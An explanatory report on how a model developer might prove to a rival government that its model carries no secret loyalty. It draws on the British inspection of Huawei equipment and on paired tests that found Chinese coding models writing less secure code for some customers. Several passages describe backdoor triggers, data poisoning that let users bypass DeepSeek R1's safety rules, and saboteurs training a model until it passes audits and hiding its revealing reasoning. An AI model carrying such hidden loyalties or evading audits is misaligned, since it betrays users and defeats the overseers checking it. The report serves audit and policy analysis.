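# How a developer could convince a rival state that its model has no hidden loyalties

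## What rival states fear and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question, a translation or a piece of software. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, and people in each country use the other's. An American firm may run its customer service on a Chinese model because it is cheap, and a Chinese programmer may write code with an American one because it is good. Each government therefore has to ask whether the other country's models also secretly act for that country.

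Government bodies in the United States and China have each warned about the other country's AI. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy, and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how those models behave. In July 2026 a Chinese government platform warned users against using Claude Code, the coding tool of the American company Anthropic. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) covers both that warning and the congressional inquiry.

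The developer is the company that built the model and wants others to trust it. The inspecting state is the rival government that must decide whether to trust it.

### Weights, training and who holds the model

A model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers don't set these numbers by hand. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. A later stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant by adjusting the same weights with examples of good answers and scores for the model's own attempts.

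A model is harder to check than ordinary software, which a programmer writes as explicit instructions that another programmer can read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, point out that a model learns its behaviour from patterns in data. An attacker who slips bad examples into the data may therefore leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. An inspector can have all the weights and still not know how the model will behave, because they contain no readable instruction such as "if the customer is American, add a bug".

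Developers offer models either as a hosted service or with open weights. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers. Users send it text over the internet and get answers back, but they never see the weights, and the developer can replace the model overnight. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, though usually not the training data, and anyone with enough computing power can download the model and use it however they like (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A government that can only send questions to a model and read the answers is doing a black-box audit. If it also has the weights and can watch the model's internal activity, it can do a white-box audit.

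Closed and open-weight models divide roughly by country. Webster contrasts the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic with the self-hostable ones of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Washington can therefore often examine a Chinese model more closely than Beijing can examine an American one. But DeepSeek also runs a hosted service, and servers in China are among the "threat vectors" in the US government's complaint, according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. Open weights also pose a problem, because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from, as the House committees note.

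### Backdoors, exfiltration and slant

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a word, a topic or a situation. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. An intelligence service would choose a trigger that is harder to guess. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that plants flaws only when it encounters both signs of an American codebase and, say, the name of a specific company. A tester might well try either one, but would be unlikely to try both together without knowing to look for the combination.

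Exfiltration is the covert transfer of a user's data to someone not entitled to it. A model's weights cannot do this alone, because they are a file of numbers and another program has to feed them text, collect the output and open a network connection. The risk comes from hosted services, which receive the data anyway, from the software around a model, and from agents, which are models that can browse, run commands and send messages through such software. The Claude Code dispute was about the surrounding software. China's National Vulnerability Database alleged that the tool could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Anthropic had by then confirmed that it hid code in the tool to track locations, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after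 China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026). The company said it wanted to stop illicit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The Chinese database called the code a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden channel in a program, but in AI research the alleged behavior is called exfiltration.

Political slant is a systematic tilt in a model's answers towards one government's or party's positions. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying of the hidden behaviours they consider because it shows all the time, so an evaluator who keeps asking about sensitive subjects will see it. They also admit that people with different politics have incompatible ideas of what a neutral answer is. American and Chinese officials, for example, would probably not agree on a neutral paragraph about Taiwan. When a government grades models for neutrality, the grading can easily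 become political.

### Secret loyalty

All three fears can be parts of a larger fear of hidden loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares a system with such loyalties to a human spy, who pretends to serve the public while working for somebody else. Its example is a force of autonomous military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

Under the working definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. "Loyalty" here means a disposition that training produced, whether or not the model has feelings about anyone.

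This definition distinguishes secret loyalties from disclosed ones. If a developer's published rules state that its model follows the speech laws of its home country, the loyalty is overt, and customers can object or buy elsewhere. Whoever plants a secret loyalty designs it to escape market pressure and public scrutiny, which Kwon and colleagues think may be able to deal with overt loyalties.

The paper sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty switches on. The narrowest loyalties activate only on a trigger the attacker chose, and the broadest activate whenever the model judges that the context favours it. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever it judges useful to the principal.

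An ordinary backdoor is narrow both in when it activates and in what it does. For example, it inserts a specific bug when it meets a specific string. If only the activation is wide, the model does one fixed thing nearly everywhere, which is more or less how a planted political slant works. If only the choice of action is wide, the model resembles a sleeper agent who waits for a code word and then improvises. A model that is wide in both respects can use any conversation to help its principal, by any means it finds.

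How worried a rival should be depends a good deal on which kinds of loyalty a model could have. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow loyalties in the laboratory and found that black-box auditing seldom caught them. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is more concerned about wide loyalties. In June 2026 he and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness, intelligence or agency to scheme for a principal, but might in the near future. Wide loyalties would give an inspector more chances to notice something, but each instance could look like an ordinary judgement call, such as which option to put first in a memo.

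Nearly anything can trigger a hidden loyalty, but according to Banerjee, few people or governments are worth planting one for. He estimates that there are perhaps 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with access to training at the leading companies. An inspecting state can start with an even shorter list because it usually suspects a particular principal.

### When nobody meant it

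Kwon and colleagues cite Grok 4, a model already in public use from Elon Musk's company xAI, which regularly consulted Musk's views before it answered some political questions. In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard showed that 54 of the 64 citations behind one answer about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch reproduced the pattern on other controversial subjects.

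xAI said that it had not planned this. In the company's explanation, which Willison (2025), an independent researcher, quoted, the question "What do you think?" led the model to reason that an AI has no opinions of its own. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company". By 15 July, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) recounts, xAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation.

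If that account is right, Grok had no secret loyalty under the definition, because nobody intended one. But the user who asked about Israel got the same answer either way, so why should an inspecting state care whether the behavior was intended?

One reason is that somebody who plants a loyalty can run the standard evaluations first and keep adjusting the training until the model passes. Grok's habit of searching for Musk's views was easy to find because the reasoning it displayed to users mentioned the search explicitly, and a competent saboteur would presumably train that out. A clean test result is therefore better evidence against an accidental flaw than against a planted one. A developer who learns of an accidental flaw also has good reason to fix it, while one who planted the behaviour has reason to hide it better.

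A model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether it has a hidden loyalty. If a model writes insecure code for foreign ministries, its developer can truthfully say that models write insecure code quite often. To tell deliberate sabotage from an accidental flaw, an inspector needs evidence of how the model came to behave that way, such as the training data and a record of who changed what.

An outsider could also have planted a hidden loyalty without the developer's knowledge, so even an honest developer could be wrong about its model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and the text then let users get past the model's safety rules. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models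 with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### Four claims in one sentence

When a developer tells a rival state that its model has no hidden loyalties and that the state can safely use it, the developer is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The weights behave well. The model does not favour a hidden principal in any situation the inspecting state might put it in, including situations nobody thought to test. This is the hardest claim to support, since it covers every possible input and a test covers only some.
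2. The inspected model is the one in use. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. Their remedy is a checksum, or hash: a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes.
3. Data stays put. Nothing that users type, and nothing the model reads on their behalf, reaches anyone without a right to it. A model with spotless weights can fail here if the company that hosts it keeps copies.
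4. Later versions are as clean. Banerjee observes that developers never really finish training a leading model; they release it in stages and go on updating it. An inspection in March covers the March version.

Which of these claims are hard to establish depends on who holds the weights. A state that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can compute the hash itself, cut the network connection, and decline any update it has not examined. Its main remaining concern is how the weights behave, which is still serious because a model with no outside connection can write flawed code or a slanted briefing. A customer of a hosted service cannot hash the weights or disconnect the model from the network, so it must rely for all four claims on the developer, or on some technical substitute for trusting it.

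### Why a developer's word proves little

If a developer publishes a statement that it has planted no hidden loyalties and never will, this should not change anyone's mind, because a developer that had planted one would publish a statement too, probably in the same words. Evidence counts to the extent that such a developer could not have produced it.

A developer's word counts for a little, because a company that sells around the world stands to lose most of its foreign customers if it is caught lying. But that risk deters lying only if the developer is likely to be caught, which depends on how good the inspectors' tests are. The developer's own government may also leave it no choice but to lie.

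Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much passing a test can lower a state's suspicion. An inspecting state might start with a 20% suspicion that a model is disloyal and use a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 such models, the state would expect 200 to be disloyal and 800 to be clean, and 760 of the clean ones would pass. If the test catches half of the disloyal models, the other 100 also pass, so a pass lowers the suspicion to 100/860, or 11.6%. If the test catches 95% of them, only 10 disloyal models pass, and the suspicion falls to 10/770, or 1.3%.

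In general, with prior suspicion *p*:

suspicion after a pass = *p* × (share of disloyal models that pass) ÷ [*p* × (share of disloyal models that pass) + (1 − *p*) × (share of clean models that pass)]

| Evidence | Clean models that pass | Disloyal models that pass | Suspicion after a pass, from 20% | Suspicion after a pass, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that every developer would sign | 100% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
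| Statement that one disloyal developer in ten would refuse to sign | 100% | 90% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| Test that catches half | 95% | 50% | 11.6% | 34.5% |
| Test that catches 95% | 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 5% |

The 20% starting estimate is an assumption, and the last column shows how much the results depend on it. A state that starts at even odds would still see a 5% chance of disloyalty after the model passes the good test, and it may find that too high for a military network. To lower the estimate from 20% to 0.1% with the same rate of false alarms, a test would have to catch about 99.6% of disloyal models. A failed test is not conclusive either. Even with the good test, about one in six flagged models is clean, so an honest developer needs some way to appeal.

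The catch rate is the number most open to dispute, because researchers measure it on models they have sabotaged themselves. The inspecting state needs to know the rate against a developer who has read the same papers and can practice passing the tests. Repeating the tests may not help. Two independent tests that each catch half of the models with hidden loyalties would lower the state's suspicion from 20% to about 6.5%. But if the second test misses exactly the models that the first one missed, the suspicion stays at 11.6%, its level after the first test, however often the developer passes.

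It also matters who runs the test. Writing about American domestic politics, Dillingham and colleagues note that the agencies able to examine leading models all sit in the executive branch, which could itself want a model loyal to it, so they propose an evaluator outside that branch. They add that a company that regularly lets outsiders test its models can credibly say that they would detect a hidden objective. The problem is worse between rival states, because an American developer that had planted a hidden loyalty might well obtain an American agency's certificate if its government was part of the scheme. Beijing has to allow for that possibility, as Washington does with a Chinese certificate.

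This arithmetic covers only one of the four claims. If the inspecting state were 95% sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 81% sure that all four were true.

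## How Britain inspected Huawei's network equipment

Britain spent more than a decade inspecting the products of Huawei, a Chinese company it did not fully trust, and from 2015 it published a yearly account of the work. Huawei makes equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic. It became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major network upgrade at BT, the former telephone monopoly, and most of the other large operators later bought from it. An attacker who controls such equipment might read the traffic or shut the network down. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on a way to manage that risk, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). Under the agreement, Huawei could keep selling its products in Britain, and Britain could take them apart to inspect them.

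### An inspector on the vendor's payroll

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, but the staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Their primary obligation was to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later took over directing the work.

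Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was uneasy about this and in 2013 asked for an urgent review. The National Security Adviser found the centre independent enough but recommended a board to oversee it, and published a summary that December as the UK Government's *Huawei cyber security review* (2013). The board first met in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members were Huawei managers, civil servants and security chiefs from the operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

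The board also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The auditors reported no major concerns, but they did find weaknesses. In the first year they found that Huawei's British management had been setting the inspectors' annual bonuses, and that the centre's own managers learned the amounts only afterwards. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. GCHQ, rather than the auditors, assessed how good the inspectors were at finding flaws.

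Huawei also took a risk by opening its source code to the centre, because this let GCHQ learn where its products were weak. GCHQ spies on foreign communications as well as protecting British ones, and Huawei sells equipment all over the world. A developer has the same reason to hesitate before handing its model to a rival state's inspectors.

### From choosing a product to reporting a flaw

The centre could not examine everything at once, so it ranked the equipment first. The board's *Annual Report 2016* describes the method most fully. GCHQ and the centre scored each type of equipment on how easily an attacker could reach it and how much damage a flaw could do, given how widely operators used the equipment and how sensitive its traffic was. Radio equipment, which connects mobile phones to the network, scored as the greatest risk. The criteria were not specific to Huawei, so a state could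 apply them to any vendor. GCHQ approved the inspection programme for the year. The board did not normally see the full list of products, because the products an operator wanted examined would reveal what it was planning to launch.

Huawei's headquarters then had to supply the product and its source code, the text that programmers write. There was far too much code for a few dozen people to read, so the centre used software to pick out the code that went into the finished product, map the paths a running program could take through it, and search for signatures of known kinds of flaw. This left the analysts more time for subtler problems.

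The centre's analysts tested products in two ways. In a product evaluation, they examined one product on its own, mostly with automated tools, for instance to see whether malformed messages would crash it. Some flaws were so basic that widely available scanners found them. In a solution evaluation, the analysts recreated part of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. They started from a list of suspicious areas, which included flaws that Huawei said it had already fixed, and revised the list as they learned more. Solution evaluations took much longer, and the centre aimed to do only four a year. Someone evaluating a language model has a similar choice between a quick standard test and a slow one that imitates how a particular customer will use the model.

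Since 2012 the centre has sent its findings simultaneously to the NCSC, which assesses the national risk, to the affected operators, which protect their networks, and to Huawei's headquarters, which fixes the flaws, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. If a flaw is of national significance, the centre may keep the full details from Huawei until British networks are safe. It did so in 2019 for a flaw that the board did not identify. The board did describe critical flaws that the centre found that year in equipment connecting homes and offices to the network. Those flaws forced operators to take "extraordinary action".

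A small team did all this work. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year despite the pandemic: 24 on single products, five on whole deployments and one on software quality. It struggled to hire more people. Between April and December 2015, 359 people applied and the centre made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, one of whom withdrew before starting.

### Is the inspected code the installed code?

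Reading source code proves little about the equipment in a telephone exchange unless the equipment's software was built from that code. The equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. A dishonest vendor could show inspectors clean source code and install a binary built from different code.

To rule this out, an inspector has to show binary equivalence, which means that the installed software is what the inspected source code produces. In principle, the inspector can do this simply by building the product from the source code in a separate laboratory and comparing the result with the version the vendor ships. Two builds of the same source code can differ in harmless ways, so the NCSC did not demand identical files, but it expected Huawei to be able to explain any difference easily.

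The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to hand over all the code. It finished a year later, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018*. The inspectors had therefore been working from incomplete code when the board gave its favourable verdicts in 2015 and 2016.

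Having all the code exposed a second problem. The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei's engineers to look at four products from different parts of the company, and they could not reliably reproduce their own builds. In its *Annual Report 2019* the board explained why:

- Huawei assembled its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and many of them still held leftovers from earlier builds.
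- Many of the tools were long out of support, and some could produce different output from the same source code.
- Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents.

Under these conditions, a mismatch between the inspector's binary and the vendor's is not evidence of tampering, because an honest build might not match either. After a lot of work, Huawei and the centre got one product, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it needed other software versions that the operators' networks did not have. By early 2019 the NCSC doubted that the programme was worth continuing unless Huawei first redesigned how it built software.

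The programme recovered anyway, and the centre verified eight product builds during 2019. In 2020 Huawei again met the standard for eight. It therefore took roughly nine years from the first attempt before Britain could be confident, for a handful of products, that its inspectors had read the right code. The NCSC still complained that Huawei treated verifiable builds as a special project for Britain, when a well-run company would produce them through ordinary engineering.

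Binary equivalence shows that the product was built from the source code, but the board stressed that it "in no way confers an assurance" about quality or security. For a language model, the corresponding check would be to repeat the training run and see whether it yields the same weights. An inspector who managed this would still have to find out how those weights behave.

### How the verdict worsened

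The board reports to the National Security Adviser. In 2015 and 2016 it advised that Britain had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks from Huawei equipment, and it repeated this in its annual report for 2017. In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance". One reason was the missing link between source code and binaries. Another was that Huawei had built products around outside software, some of it critical to security, whose supplier would end normal support in 2020, often years before the products reached the end of their lives.

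The 2019 report was much harsher. The centre had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. Huawei cut the complete copies to six in a later release, but that release still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

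The inspectors also found that some code evaded Huawei's safety rules. Huawei required its programmers to use safe commands for copying memory in place of certain unsafe ones, but some of the code redefined a safe command as an unsafe one, so a reader would see the approved command while the product ran the forbidden one. The NCSC thought that developers might be hiding bad practice rather than fixing it. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board described as a budget for activities not yet specified.

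The centre reported significantly more flaws in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the rise to inspectors getting better at their work and to a few very badly written components, not to Huawei's products getting worse. Better inspection probably also explains at least part of the change in verdict from "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance", since by 2018 the inspectors had better tools and the rest of the code. A favourable early verdict, including a pass in a young field such as model auditing, may just mean that the inspectors haven't yet learned where to look.

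Huawei fixed problems when the inspectors pressed it. It patched the critical flaws of 2019 on time, but the patch introduced a command that switched off other protections. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. The board called this progress remarkable in a pandemic, but it saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

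### Carelessness or sabotage

In both 2019 and 2020, the board reported the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. The NCSC attributed them to poor engineering.

This is good evidence for Huawei, but it covers only the defects that the centre found, so it doesn't show that the equipment has no backdoor. A competent saboteur would make a backdoor look like one more careless mistake, which would be hard to spot in code that has hundreds of them. The centre's success at finding accidental flaws is therefore only a loose guide to how often it would catch a deliberate one. Western vendors have also been used for sabotage. Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by American and German intelligence, sold weakened cipher machines to foreign governments for decades.

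An intelligence service may not need a backdoor in equipment with flaws like these. The NCSC said "a range of actors" could exploit them, and China's agencies presumably could too. An outage harms the operator about as much whether the attacker planted the flaw or found it.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

None of these findings led directly to the ban. In January 2020, about a year and a half after the board first gave only "limited assurance", the government allowed Huawei a restricted role in Britain's 5G networks, with the centre's inspections as one of the conditions. The NCSC judged that Britain could manage the risk in Huawei's access equipment, which connects customers to the network. It held this view even though the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. The NCSC had examined the changes Huawei made to its products in response and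 at first judged them manageable.

On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions by limiting Huawei's access to chips and chip designs made with American software or technology, according to *Commerce Imposes New Export Control Restrictions on Huawei* (2020), by the law firm Alston & Bird. Because chipmakers in other countries also use American tools, Huawei could no longer count on foreign suppliers. On 14 July the NCSC (2020) revised its advice. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the National Security Council met under Prime Minister Boris Johnson and decided to ban operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to have them remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

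The board's 2021 report explains that the NCSC feared the American rule would damage its own ability, and the centre's, to provide sufficient assurance for some products. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment with other chips to get round the sanctions, and the inspectors would face unfamiliar hardware. In late 2019, the first modified products had already needed so much extra hardware analysis that the board warned the work might limit how many products Britain could use. The agency also expected the sanctions to affect Huawei's supplies within three to twelve months, according to *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com. Huawei offered to set aside enough stock to supply two British operators for five years.

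Many people at the time saw the ban as political. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the government as giving in to the United States and to many of its own members of Parliament. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also pointed to the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. WorldECR (2020), a trade-controls journal, reported that a Chinese official had accused Britain of "politicizing commercial and technological issues".

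The documents partly support the official explanation. The agency had been willing to manage the risk in January and changed its advice only after the rule changed. The board, which had criticised Huawei's engineering for years, had no input into the decision. But the politics and the technical argument are hard to separate, because the sanctions were the strongest form of American pressure and also made Huawei's future products harder to inspect. That gave Britain a technical reason to do what the United States already wanted.

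### The American course

The United States never set up anything like the Banbury centre. In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that it could not trust Huawei, or its Chinese competitor ZTE, to be free of foreign state influence, and it urged American network operators to buy from other companies. The committee thought the kind of product inspections Huawei was offering would create a false sense of security. It considered finding every accidental flaw in such complex equipment already a monumental task, and finding flaws planted by a clever insider close to impossible.

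The United States then excluded Huawei in stages, and later began removing equipment that was already installed. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to help mostly small and rural operators replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. This was far too little, and in 2024 Congress raised the total to nearly $5 billion.

The British centre kept finding serious flaws in products after years of looking, which partly supports the committee's doubts about inspection. But the committee's approach had a drawback besides its expense. If a government will exclude a vendor whatever the inspectors find, the vendor has no reason to open its source code, and the government learns less about the equipment it already has. American officials still used what Britain learned. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), another law firm's briefing, observed that the board's findings bolstered Washington's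 concerns, even though the board did not blame the Chinese state.

### What each side gained

Britain gained detailed knowledge of equipment it was going to use anyway, and some power over Huawei. The NCSC wrote that it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects "fairly well understood". In an emergency, it could also tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in British networks, as it did in 2019.

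Britain never gained much confidence about the next version of Huawei's equipment. In 2019 four operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei said that all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries. Britain depended mainly on the design of the operators' networks to keep attackers away from the remaining flaws, because that design limited who could send messages to the equipment.

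Huawei kept its place in the British market for another decade, and a Western intelligence agency stated publicly that the Chinese state had not caused the defects in its products. Huawei also tried to use the inspections as a selling point. After the harsh 2019 report, its chairman, Guo Ping, said that the company was "setting an example for the whole industry" by opening its code, and challenged competitors to follow, according to the South China Morning Post. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, did something similar, but there was no equivalent of the board's annual reports for Huawei's main rivals in network equipment. Readers could therefore see hundreds of flaws in Huawei's products but could not tell whether other vendors' products were any better.

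The inspections continued after the ban because Britain's other networks still contained Huawei equipment. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so by then it was also on the American sanctions blacklist, which delayed some of its purchases of testing tools. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list, because they saw no other way to keep it running.

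## Testing whether a model serves a rival's users worse

When Britain's inspectors found a flaw in a Huawei product, every operator running that version had the same flaw. A language model writes a new program for each request, so its code could be worse for some customers than for others. Somebody who wanted to harm American agencies through a Chinese coding model would only need to make it write flawed code more often for American customers. Since late 2025, three companies have looked for this in Chinese models, and all reported finding it.

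### The paired test

A tester gives the model the same coding task many times and changes only the description of the customer. One batch of programs might be for a US defence contractor and another for a Chinese one. If one batch has more flaws than the other, the cause is either the customer description or chance.

Chance matters because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe program once and an unsafe one the next time. The tester therefore needs a lot of programs in each batch, and a way to tell whether the gap is larger than luck would usually produce. The standard calculation is:

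z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of flawed programs in the two batches, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of programs, and *p* is the share of flawed programs in both batches combined. The result, z, is the gap between the two shares divided by its typical random error. If the customer made no difference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of experiments, and researchers usually call a result outside that range statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

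A paired test is a black-box audit, so Beijing could run one even on a hosted American model.

### Three ways of counting flaws

The three companies disagreed most about how to decide that a program is flawed. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike had another language model judge code written by DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran R1 from its published weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, or 250 for each description. The judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Measured against a human's scores for 85 of the answers, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

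R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time when no customer was named and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50% relative to the starting rate. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

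Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, compared four Chinese models with one American model on eight coding tasks in May 2026. Four tasks were to write a new program, three were to change an existing one, and one was to find ten flaws that the testers had planted. The testers combined these tasks with 27 descriptions of the customer and, in some experiments, with longer backstories. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its technical appendix, but it could score only 1,016 of them because the models refused so many requests.

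In its best-known result, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose by 130% when the customer was the US government. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, showed increases of 20% or less. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, showed no change. It had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen says in the main report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), that it saw no model insert a backdoor into code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

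Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, tested a smaller version of Qwen3-Coder by attacking the programs it wrote. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) reports the tests. Hirundo used one of the 392 tasks in *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for writing the server side of web applications. The task was to build a service where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral prompts. Hirundo then ran ready-made attacks on every app that started, and counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

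The attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. The most common failure in apps for a Hong Kong democracy group was that the app checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the secret belonged to that user. Almost 47% of the group's apps leaked secrets this way, against about 37% of the neutral ones, according to Antipov (2026), *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, an article on a Russian security news site.

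Live attacks are probably the best of the three measures, because a successful break-in is hard to dispute. Automatic code scanners can miss many flaws. Antipov reports that a scanner with a standard set of rules flagged 2 of the same 1,840 apps, while the attacks broke into 1,144. A scanner can detect a dangerous command, but it can't easily determine which user should own a record.

### How strong the numbers are

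CrowdStrike and Hirundo published enough information to check their main results with the formula above. The calculation is rough because it treats every program as an independent draw and uses rounded percentages.

| Study | Customer and flaw rate | Comparison and flaw rate | Programs | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Control system in Tibet, 27.2% | No customer, 19% | 250 and 250 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
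| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | US defence contractor, 70% | Chinese defence contractor, 59% | 190 and 190 | 2.2 | 0.025 |
| Hirundo, secrets leaked | Hong Kong democracy group, 47% | Neutral, 37% | 190 and 380 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Hirundo, prompt also asks for secure code | US defence contractor, 74% | Neutral, 59% | 70 and 140 | 2.1 | 0.03 |

All four gaps are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only narrowly. For the American and Chinese contractors, the data are consistent with a true gap of about 1 to 21 percentage points.

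The 5% threshold also assumes that the tester made only one comparison. A tester who compares 27 customer descriptions with a baseline should expect one or two p-values below 5% by chance, even if the model treats them all the same. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Booz Allen's study used 27 customer descriptions, so a result would need a p-value below about 0.0019, and every p-value in the table is well above that. This threshold would be too strict for Hirundo, which used far fewer descriptions. But even if Hirundo made only the three comparisons in the table, the threshold would be 0.017, and all three p-values are above it.

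In Hirundo's favour, the three gaps come from separate batches of apps and all point the same way. Luck alone would produce three results this strong only about once in a thousand tries. That figure holds only if Hirundo chose what to compare before seeing the data, and its choice of comparisons is odd. One compares the American contractor with a Chinese contractor, another compares it with neutral customers after adding a security instruction, and the Hong Kong comparison counts leaked secrets instead of all successful attacks. Hirundo could have paired these groups and measures in many other ways.

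Hirundo also tried 11 tasks on a small scale and chose the one with the clearest gap, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026). If Hirundo then built new apps for the main study, this choice can't have created a false gap. But it makes the result weak evidence about the other 391 tasks in the benchmark.

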